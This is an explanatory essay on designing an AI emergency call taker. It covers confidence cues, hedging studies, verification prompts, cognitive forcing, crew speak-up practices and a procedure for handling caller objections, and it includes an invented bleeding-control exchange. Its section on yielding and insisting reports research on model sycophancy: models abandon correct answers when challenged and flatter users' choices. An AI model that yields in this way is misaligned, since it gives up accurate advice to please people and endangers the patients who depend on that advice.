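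Real models do about as well as the overconfident AI. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds that most scores fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model has to withhold more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. An AI call taker that spoke only when sure would make fewer mistakes but leave callers without many instructions they needed.

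The role developers give the AI may make matters worse. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that models are prone to overconfidence when a prompt casts them as experts. Grace and colleagues told ChatGPT to give "authoritative" instruction, which did not encourage it to express doubt.

### What listeners make of the AI's confidence

A reliable measure of an AI's confidence helps callers only if it reaches them. Steyvers and colleagues ran online experiments in which 301 people read a language model's answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Their internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident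 in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models include phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording. To simulate an AI that expresses its real confidence, the researchers kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal score. With these responses, people made better-calibrated estimates and could better tell which answers were right.

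But their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants did not know the subjects, so learning that an answer was doubtful did not tell them which other answer to choose. Across these experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A caller with no first-aid training is in a similar position. If the AI tells her "I'm not sure you should raise his shoulder," it may well be reporting its confidence accurately, but she still has to decide whether to raise it.

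### Numbers and spoken hedges

On a phone line, the AI would have to say its confidence aloud, either as a number or in words. A number is more precise, but people disagree about what it means. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

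Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, maths or medication. People trusted percentages the least of the six designs compared, and significantly less than plain labels of high or low confidence, but the differences were small. Across the designs that expressed confidence, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low confidence at 3.62. Nobody had to act on the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a spoken "30%" would stop a caller from following an instruction.

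Spoken hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", are an alternative. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a way to choose hedges whose usual meaning to people matches the model's numerical confidence. But small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

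| Opening | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The table is a good reason for an AI not to hedge an instruction that is probably right and urgently needed. If callers reacted like the people in the experiment, nearly all of them would stop relying on an AI that said "I'm not sure" before telling them to start chest compressions. Callers would probably react less strongly, since a person alone with a patient has fewer alternatives than someone answering an experiment's questions.

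According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), earlier research has established that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For one group, the AI hedged half of its answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."). For another, it used impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

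| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answer without hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answer with hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answer without hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Overall, people in the first-person group answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for those whose AI never hedged. The improvement in the impersonal group was smaller and not statistically significant. The breakdown in the table comes from an exploratory analysis, so its figures are less certain.

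A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, these figures mean that first-person hedges improve accuracy overall only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ 11.4). For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. An AI that is right nine times out of ten and hedges at random would therefore make its users less accurate. Its hedges would help only if it reserved them for instructions that are much more likely than average to be wrong.

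Callers might also benefit less than these participants did. Kim and colleagues let participants use any resources, and participants took about two minutes per question. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Hedges worked partly because people looked elsewhere, which a caller with both hands on a wound cannot do.

Some ways of showing uncertainty even discourage checking. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI more. Marking it at the level of relations within the answer made people less likely to click on links or search the web. People shown these relation-level markings may have felt, like Warren's interviewee, that the AI had done the checking for them.

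### Asking about one observable fact

If the AI says "I may be wrong", the caller has a reason to worry but no way to act on it. A verification prompt gives her a small task, such as checking whether blood is soaking through the cloth, and her answer can change what the AI tells her next.

Some invented numbers show why this is more useful. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that the bleeding is still out of control. Blood soaks through the cloth in 80% of cases where the bleeding is out of control and in 10% of cases where it is not. If the caller says that blood is coming through, the probability rises to:

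(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

If she says the cloth is dry, it falls to about 5%. A disclaimer would have left it at 20%. Unlike a disclaimer, which casts the same doubt on every call, the prompt distinguishes calls in which the plan is failing from those in which it is working.

A verification prompt also requires the AI to identify which observation would change its advice, rather than estimate exactly how likely it is to be wrong. An emergency protocol already contains many such observations in the form of questions, and confidence can help the AI choose among them. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends that systems give both their confidence and the reasons when it is low, so that people know when to look more closely. For example, if the AI can't tell whether a patient is breathing, it can say so and ask someone to watch his chest.

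Grace and colleagues give "Please double-check the gauze placement" as an example of a verification prompt. It is better than a general warning because it directs attention to one thing. But a novice who doesn't know where the gauze should be can only confirm that it is where she put it. The question "Can you see any part of the wound that the cloth isn't covering?" makes clear that the cloth should cover the whole wound, and she can answer it with one word, without moving her hands.

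The AI's wording also affects safety. A caller who hears "check the wound" may lift the cloth to look, which releases the pressure. The AI should ask about something she can already see, or tell her to keep pressing while she looks. It should also avoid questions that she might say yes to out of politeness. If the AI has misheard an address, "Is that 14 Oak Street?" makes it easy for a frightened person to agree. Asking her to say the address again gives the AI independent evidence.

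A verification prompt can fail if the caller misjudges the patient's condition. If the AI asks whether her father is breathing, the daughter may say yes because she hears him gasping, and the AI would then be more confident in the wrong instruction. A question about how often his chest rises would be harder to answer incorrectly. The prompt is also pointless if the AI ignores the answer, as it did when participant 15 reported that the bleeding was not slowing.

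*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises research from other settings showing that similar prompts, which force people to think before they accept an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance but take effort. A caller can spare little effort, so the AI should ask only about facts that could change the next step.

Professional call takers could use the same approach. The Copenhagen alert, for example, could have suggested asking the caller to describe the patient's breathing.

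### Feedback on the first aid

Live feedback addresses a different problem, which is that the caller may carry out a correct instruction badly. In the bleeding simulation, at least 12 people failed even though the AI had told them to use a cloth, apply pressure and maintain it. They needed to know what they were doing wrong, which they could not have learned from a confidence score or a disclaimer.

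CPR has the most developed technology for this. A sensor between the rescuer's hands and the patient's chest measures the compressions, and a voice, tone or light prompts the rescuer to push harder, faster or more slowly. In trials, these devices have generally brought compressions closer to the recommended depth and rate, but they have not consistently improved survival. Survival also depends on how soon CPR begins, how quickly a defibrillator arrives and what caused the arrest, so better compressions may save too few extra lives for a trial to detect. Much of this research has involved professionals and trainees. Untrained callers have more room to improve, but they will rarely have a sensor.

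On an ordinary call, the signal would have to come from somewhere else. Live video could show where her hands are and whether her arms are straight, but someone has to hold the phone or prop it up. It would show compression depth poorly and pressure on a wound hardly at all. A phone's motion sensor can register compressions if the phone moves with her hands, but not if it is on the floor on speaker. Sound is easier to use. If she counts aloud, software can time the count and tell her to speed up, though it cannot measure how deep she is pushing.

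For bleeding, the AI would depend mainly on what the caller reports. People are poor judges of their own technique, as shown by the participants who praised the AI's advice but scored 2 out of 5. Asking about the blood is therefore better than asking "Are you pressing firmly?" But if the bleeding continues, the AI has to work out whether the caller is pressing too lightly, has missed the wound or needs a different treatment. A pressure sensor could help tell these apart, because bleeding that continued under firm pressure would suggest that the caller is pressing in the wrong place or needs a different treatment.

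Grace and colleagues also suggest comparing the team's progress with first-aid benchmarks, such as the time to the first action or the critical steps still missing. They mention visual and auditory indicators. A caller watching the patient can't look at a display, and hearing that 90 seconds have passed may only frighten her. She can act on a missing step if the AI names it ("Now put your other hand on top"). But the AI can wrongly take her silence to mean she has missed a step and tell her to do something she has already done, which would distract her and give her a reason to trust it less.

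Warren's experiment suggests that feedback on results could affect trust much more than stated confidence does. After the researchers revealed whether the chatbot's answer was correct, the confidence and source indicators no longer made a significant difference to trust. Trust in right and wrong answers, however, differed by almost two standard deviations, which is a very large gap. Those participants had researchers to tell them which answers were correct. During an emergency, nobody on the call can do that, and bleeding can continue even when the caller and the AI have done everything right.

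### Cues that appear only when trust seems misplaced

*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring information about a system's reliability can increase people's workload. People may also take in the information without using it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

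*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested cues that appear only when someone seems to trust a system too much. In an online simulation, participants flew a drone over a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect the image themselves or leave it to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a thunderstorm. An on-screen indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout.

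The researchers could not observe trust directly, so they inferred it from choices. They counted a person as over-trusting if she chose the automatic inspection when she was likely to do better herself. A cue appeared if she had also done this at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The results come from 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 flew off course and did not finish in time.

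| Cue | Inspected manually in bad weather | Correct in bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour in the storm, even though the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", changed people's choices most. People who saw it were also significantly better than those without cues at distinguishing roads with potholes from roads without them, although the groups did not differ significantly in their overall share of correct inspections.

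Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it referred to the choice people had to make, and they recommend cues that point to a possible next action. This supports verification prompts over vague warnings only indirectly, because the study did not compare the two. They also suspect that the noise of the drone and the storm masked the falling tone. On a 9-1-1 call, shouting, traffic or a smoke alarm could drown out a tone, and the caller would not know what it meant.

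A cue about when to rely on the AI was much easier to design for the drone task than it would be for an emergency call. The researchers controlled the drone's reliability and knew roughly how well people could inspect the images themselves. Participants could also inspect an image with one click, which was the better option in bad weather because their own inspections were about 86% accurate. A caller seldom has a better option than the medical instructions she is given, so telling her that following an instruction "might not be a good idea" could leave her with nothing to do. Such a cue makes more sense for facts she can judge herself, such as her address.

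Brief messages do not always have an effect. In a search-and-rescue game on a computer grid, 54 people worked with an AI teammate that used four modes of communication, based on ability, benevolence and integrity. The modes generally made no significant difference to people's trust or to how well their reliance matched the AI's performance. Messages that stressed the AI's good intentions were associated with lower trust late in the game, but this could be chance, given the several comparisons and few participants. The game was also not a real emergency, and the messages were text on a screen.

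An adaptive system on a real call would have to detect misplaced trust from very little evidence. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that directly assessing whether trust is calibrated requires independent evidence of how well the system performs. The AI usually has only its own confidence and the caller's answers. If it is unsure of an address but the caller confirms it at once, it can ask her to repeat the address. But if it has confidently mistaken gasping for breathing, nothing will trigger a cue. The AI should therefore ask about the most dangerous possibilities, such as abnormal breathing, on every call where they could apply, however confident it is.

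## Letting people question the AI and take the lead

When the AI asks about the cloth or the patient's breathing, the caller can correct it only on that point. Grace and colleagues also propose that people should be able to override, question or verify the AI's recommendations whenever they need to, without making the work less efficient. They add that the AI could sometimes ask who should lead, for example by saying, "Do you want me to take the lead now?" They did not test either idea.

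Questioning an AI always takes some time, because even a one-word objection takes up a turn in the conversation. A realistic aim is to let the caller object without using her hands and get an answer in one sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work. A caller who has to find a keypad or remember a special phrase will probably object less often than one who can just say, "That's not right."

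### Four ways to challenge an instruction

The mildest way to challenge the AI is to ask for a reason. The daughter might say, "Why does he have to be on the floor?" The AI should answer with one reason that she can check, such as "The mattress sinks when you push, so his chest doesn't get pressed." She can feel whether the mattress sinks, but she has no way to check a claim that the floor is the recommended position.

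An AI's explanations may do harm when people cannot check them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on an AI more, and much of the increase came on trials where the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

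A reason can also give the caller information they lack. The National Academies point out that people may distrust an AI because it acts on more information than they have, even if it is performing well. If a caller wants to drive the patient to hospital, telling them "The ambulance is two minutes away" may persuade them to wait.

A caller can also report contrary evidence, such as blood coming from a place the AI has not mentioned. The AI should repeat what she reported, so she knows it heard her correctly, and tell her whether the instruction changes.

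If the caller refuses a step, the AI has to find out why rather than repeat the instruction in the same words. "No, I can't" may mean that the patient is too heavy, that there is smoke in the room, that she is frightened or that she thinks the instruction is wrong. If she is in danger, the AI should immediately tell her to get to safety. If she isn't strong enough, it can ask whether a neighbour could help. If she is frightened, it can break the step into smaller ones.

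Finally, the person can take over. A nurse who finds a stranger collapsed in the street may say that she knows what to do and only needs an ambulance. The AI should then stop giving step-by-step instructions and support her by confirming the location, keeping time and counting compressions aloud, for example. It should also tell her that she is now leading, because otherwise each may wait for the other to act. If she seems to have missed something dangerous, the AI should still speak up.

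Callers can also take control from the AI by asking for a human call taker. The AI should then transfer them and tell them to continue first aid while they wait.

### When to ask who should lead

Grace and colleagues suggest discussing roles when the AI is uncertain, has incomplete information or is only offering suggestions, if there is time. Their sample question is a poor fit for these conditions because it offers the AI more control when the AI has the least information. A frightened novice is also likely to say yes, regardless of who should lead.

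Asking "Has anyone there had first-aid training?" would be more useful because the answer is a fact the AI can act on. The best times to ask are when something has changed, such as when another person arrives or the AI can no longer hear properly. If nobody answers, the AI should keep leading, since a patient who needs compressions cannot wait for the people around him to agree on their roles.

The caller and the AI can each lead on what they can check. The caller can have the final word on what is in front of her, including the address, the position of the wound and whether the room is safe, while the AI leads on the medical steps. This division changes if the caller turns out to have medical training.

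### How crews learn to speak up

Airline crews had a similar problem long before anyone proposed an AI call taker. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. His crew knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make him land in time. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US investigators recommended that airlines train captains to involve their crews and train other crew members to be assertive. The training that developed in this period, called crew resource management, later spread to hospitals.

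One of its practices is closed-loop communication. The person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the person who gave it confirms or corrects the repetition. El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) reviewed 89 paediatric trauma resuscitations and found that teams completed orders sooner when they closed the loop. The researchers did not assign teams to communicate this way, so better-organised teams may have been more likely both to close the loop and to complete orders quickly.

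Graded assertiveness is a way for junior staff to raise a concern in increasingly direct steps. In one version, called PACE, they probe, alert, challenge and finally declare an emergency. A trainee might first ask whether the surgeon has seen the blood pressure, then say that it is dangerously low, then ask the surgeon to stop, and finally call for help. The first step is polite enough for a nervous person to take, and the later ones make it clear that the concern is serious.

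Under the two-challenge rule, a team member who gets no adequate response to a safety concern raises it again. If the second attempt also fails, a pilot may take the controls from the other pilot, and a member of a hospital team may stop the procedure or call someone more senior.

Training can change how people use these practices, at least for a while. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) put 40 anaesthesia trainees through simulated operations in which colleagues pressed them to do questionable things. After a debriefing that taught the two-challenge rule, the trainees challenged senior doctors more often and more effectively in a second simulation, but they did not improve at challenging a nurse. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

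Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up or to a control group, then watched both groups in a simulation. The workshop made no significant difference to speaking up. Habits may be harder to change in experienced staff, or a single workshop may not be enough.

A stranger on the phone has not had even that workshop. Crew members share a vocabulary and know what normal looks like, so they recognise "I'm concerned" as a formal warning. The daughter may only say, "Are you sure? He looks funny." An AI call taker would have to treat this as a challenge and ask what she can see, because she may not object more forcefully later.

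The last step of the two-challenge rule, taking over, is the least suitable for callers because, unlike a co-pilot who can fly the plane, a caller may not know how to treat the patient. A safer version would bring in a human call taker after two challenges that the AI has not resolved. Separate software could count the challenges, so that the decision would not depend on the AI noticing its own mistake.

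Closed-loop communication carries over better because the AI can do most of it. It can repeat what the caller reports and ask her to say when she has completed a step. The AI can also use graded assertiveness itself. If the caller stops compressions, it can begin with encouragement, then say plainly that the patient's heart is not pumping and that she must start again.

### Making people think before they accept advice

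Besides having crews practise before an emergency, another approach is to change how they receive the AI's advice. Cognitive forcing functions interrupt people to make them think before they see or accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine and other safety-critical work, where a checklist or a short "time-out" before a diagnosis serves the same purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought the idea to AI advice with an experiment. Participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis covered 199 participants.

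Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with its stated confidence. Others had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it or give their own answer first, depending on the forcing design. The researchers first analysed the three forcing designs as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

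| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference.

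The overall result suggests that forcing had a cost when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that people were correct about 72% of the time when the AI was right and they saw its advice at once, and about 67% of the time with forcing. On these estimates, forcing cost about 5 percentage points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the average effect would be:

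(0.1 × 19) − (0.9 × 5) = −2.6 percentage points

The 5-point loss is only a rough guide, because it comes from rounded averages and the researchers did not test it. But it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic about overriding an accurate AI.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A centre that chose a design by asking callers which they preferred could therefore pick the one that protected them least.

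The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people high in this trait who got the whole answer right, including the replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved on the easier part of the task, choosing what to remove.

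Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. In a diabetes-management task described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), questions from the AI encouraged deeper reflection but may have lowered performance and trust. The review *Who Does What* notes that forcing may have worsened automation bias in some studies.

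Some questions seem to reduce over-reliance on AI more than others. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing before judging its draft. Some had to identify what the plan assumed, some had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, and others did both. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without increasing mental workload, and adding the second question brought no further benefit. Yet people thought the question about a different step was more helpful.

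Time pressure also changes how well a forcing design works. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens by following sets of rules. Those under time pressure answered faster when they saw the AI's advice first, but also over-relied on it more. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who relied heavily on the AI could become more accurate if they had to answer before seeing the advice. The researchers could predict who those people were from the first half of the session, but an AI has no such history to use in an emergency call.

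Forcing does not always cause a delay. In the Drexel University experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), emergency care providers saw the AI's recommendation only at the end of each case. Many had already made an initial decision by then, so the recommendation often prompted them to check it. AI support did not slow them down. Some providers liked having a check on their thinking, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

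Professionals may tolerate such designs better than the public does. A researcher named Riva told Communications of the ACM that people usually abandon consumer systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions. Callers cannot easily abandon 9-1-1, but they can hang up or stop listening.

None of these experiments involved emergency callers. A novice caller could only guess at the treatment, so forcing makes more sense for what she can see. The AI can make her look before she agrees. It can ask where the blood is coming from before it suggests a location, or adapt the question about assumptions to "Where else is he bleeding?"

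### Yielding and insisting

Speaking up doesn't help a caller if the AI gives in when she is mistaken or sticks to its instruction when she is right. Giving in to please the user is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, even though the company's rules prohibit this.

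Fanous and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in *SycEval* by asking versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputing the answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenger in about 58% of cases. They went from wrong to right in about 44% of all cases and from right to wrong in about 15%. The researchers called both kinds of change sycophantic, but on an emergency call a change from wrong to right would usually be welcome.

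Rebuttals that cited a source produced the most changes from right answers to wrong ones, while plain contradiction produced the most changes from wrong answers to right ones. A caller who says "I read that you should let a wound breathe" is also citing a source, so the AI may give her remark more weight than it deserves. A caller's claim to be a nurse could have a similar effect, and the AI cannot verify it over the phone.

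Medical knowledge alone does not stop models from following illogical requests. Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell patients to avoid a drug and take another instead, although both names referred to the same drug. The models could match the names correctly, yet some complied with every request. They refused much more often when the researchers told them they could refuse and should recall the relevant facts first.

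Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that language models were less likely to change an answer when shown that they had given it earlier, but gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An AI call taker could therefore stick with a mistaken instruction for several turns, then abandon a correct one because the caller objected.

User ratings are a poor way to correct an AI's tendency to yield to users. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on questions about personal conduct and found that the models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated the agreeable answers as better and trusted the model more. An AI call taker trained on callers' satisfaction might well learn to yield to them.

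The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The tests also used typed text, and nobody was frightened or short of time. The tests show that a model can give in to a bad argument even when it has the knowledge to reject it. A centre would have to measure how often this happens with its own system, using spoken challenges about first aid.

### What the developers' rules say

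OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow, and a centre that builds a call taker on one of these models inherits those rules. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, by OpenAI (2025), lists ways to limit the damage from errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also ranks possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits first aid fairly well, since hedging a correct instruction can stop people from following it.

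Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It says the model should treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and be open about how confident it is. When life is at risk, the model must refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, regardless of instructions from the business using it.

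The user's choices carry less weight on most emergency calls, because the person deciding is not the person who may die. An adult may refuse treatment for her own cut, but if she wants to stop pressing on her neighbour's wound, the AI also has to consider the neighbour. Similarly, the Model Spec's general rule of obeying users has exceptions for harmful instructions.

Neither document is a first-aid protocol, and the rule about referring people to emergency services does not help much once the caller has reached them. The centre would have to write its own rule for disagreements. Errors on an emergency call are serious enough to make predictability critical. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in its models, but under its constitution clear rules make sense in such cases.

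Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic states that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

### A procedure for disagreement

Closed-loop communication, the two-challenge rule and the research on sycophancy suggest a procedure for an AI call taker to follow when someone objects to its instruction. No experiment has tested the procedure as a whole.

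1. Restate the new fact in a few words.
2. Check the instruction again in the light of that fact.
3. Change course if the fact warrants it, and say what to do now.
4. Otherwise keep to the instruction and give one reason.
5. Bring in a human call taker if the disagreement persists.

Restating the fact lets the caller correct anything the AI misheard. It also separates what she has observed from what she wants to do about it. If she has given only an opinion, the AI has no fact to restate and should ask what she can see.

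Some invented numbers show why the AI should give more weight to an observation than to an objection. Suppose it is 90% sure that it has told the caller to press in the right place. Callers object to 60% of wrong instructions but also to 20% of right ones, because pressing on a wound is unpleasant. After a bare objection, the probability that the instruction is right falls to:

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 75%

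Now suppose she reports blood pouring from a different place, which callers do in 80% of cases where the AI has chosen the wrong place and in 5% where it has chosen the right one. The probability falls to:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 36%

After the bare objection, the instruction is still probably right, so the AI should keep to it while asking what she sees. After the report, it should change the instruction. If she only repeats herself more loudly, the probability that the instruction is right should hardly change. But repetition can also mean that the AI has misunderstood her, which is a good reason for the procedure to end with a human.

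The AI should give only one reason, because a caller with her hands on a wound cannot follow an argument. A second reason would also invite debate, and in a long debate the AI has more chances to give in.

The harm a mistake would do matters as well as its probability. If a caller says that the room is filling with smoke, the AI should tell her to get out even if she may be mistaken. It should require much stronger evidence before agreeing that a caller can stop compressions on someone who is not breathing.

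### An invented exchange

The following exchange is invented. A man has put his arm through a glass door, and his neighbour has called 9-1-1. She has a towel but no tourniquet. The AI asked whether there was glass in the wound, and she said there was none. It told her to press the towel on a cut on his forearm.

"It's not coming from there," she says. "There's a bigger cut higher up, above his elbow, and it's pouring."

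"The heavy bleeding is above his elbow," the AI replies. "Move the towel there now and press hard with both hands. Tell me when you're pressing."

She says that she is. A minute later, the AI asks whether blood is still coming through the towel.

"No, it's nearly stopped. I'm going to take the towel off and let the air get to it."

"It has nearly stopped," the AI says. "Keep pressing, because lifting the towel can start the bleeding again."

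"But my arms are shaking, and I'm sure I read that wounds need air."

"Your arms are tired. Straighten them and lean over him so that your weight does the pressing. Can anyone there take over from you?"

"There's nobody here. I really think I should let go."

"Please don't let go. I'm bringing a colleague onto the line while you keep pressing."

The neighbour's first challenge was based on something she could see and the AI could not. The AI accepted it without asking her to prove it, and the change took only as long as moving the towel. If the AI had insisted on the forearm, it would have wasted her effort while he bled from the larger wound.

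Her second challenge also began with a true observation, but she drew the wrong conclusion from it. The bleeding had slowed because she was pressing. Public training in bleeding control teaches people to keep pressing until medical help takes over, so the AI acknowledged the improvement and kept to its instruction. When she mentioned her arms, the AI had her press differently but did not agree that she could stop. She also cited something she had read, but it added no fact about the patient, and the AI did not argue about it.

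The right answer would have been different if she had said that she could now feel a piece of glass sticking out of the wound. Pressing straight down could have driven the glass deeper, so the AI should then have told her to leave it where it was and press on either side of it. An AI trained only to stand firm might have told her to keep pressing straight down.

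## When stopping to question does harm

The neighbour in the invented exchange kept pressing on the towel while she argued. If she had let go to make her point, the man would have bled more, whether or not she was right. The case against inviting callers to reassess an AI's instructions starts from situations like this and has four premises:

1. In the worst emergencies, delay costs lives.
2. Untrained callers seldom notice that a medical instruction is wrong.
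3. Good instructions are often better than a caller's own judgement.
4. Doubt can stop people from acting at all.

If all four are true, the AI should give short, confident orders and callers should carry them out. People can make this argument while accepting that some patients will die because a caller followed a bad instruction, provided that more would die because callers stopped to question good ones.

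### What a delay costs

The best evidence about delay comes from cardiac arrest. According to the review *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, cell injury begins within 60 to 90 seconds after circulation stops, and irreversible brain injury accelerates after about four minutes without CPR.

Survival figures for cardiac arrest suggest that delay does harm. The American Heart Association's *CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024) describes an analysis of 198,869 witnessed arrests in a US registry. Patients who got CPR from a bystander within two minutes were 81% more likely to leave hospital alive than those who got none. Patients who waited up to ten minutes were only 19% more likely to do so.

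In another analysis, of 78,048 witnessed arrests in which a bystander gave CPR, the odds of survival were 9% lower when CPR began after two to three minutes, and 27% lower after four to five, than when it began within one minute. About 19% of all the patients survived. If 20% of those who got CPR in the first minute survived, the lower odds correspond to survival of about 18.5% and 15.4%, so each minute of delay meant very roughly one more death per 100 patients. At that rate, a ten-second question would mean one more death per 600 patients. The true effect may be smaller, because people who get CPR quickly may have other advantages, such as a trained bystander or a defibrillator nearby.

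A pause in chest compressions can do more harm than its length suggests, because the pressure they build up in the arteries drops quickly when the rescuer stops and takes several more compressions to restore.

But much of the delay on real calls comes before anyone can question an instruction. John Ayers, an epidemiologist at UC San Diego, writes in Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* that dispatchers take about 75 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest and that compressions start nearly three minutes into the call. Reluctance, argument and the effort of getting the patient onto the floor may each account for some of the 100 seconds or so between recognition and compressions. Some questions also save time, because compressions can start sooner if asking about the patient's breathing reveals that he is gasping.

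The first premise is therefore true of cardiac arrest, severe bleeding and choking, but not of a sprained wrist or a small burn, where a caller can usually ask several questions without harming anyone.

### What callers can notice

Untrained people miss many errors in medical advice, as the earlier experiments showed. They may also be unable to tell whether they are following a correct instruction properly. Protocols often tell bystanders to press the chest 50 to 60 mm deep, and Kim, Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether laypeople can judge that depth. If an AI mistakenly told a caller to press 30 mm deep, she would probably have no reason to object.

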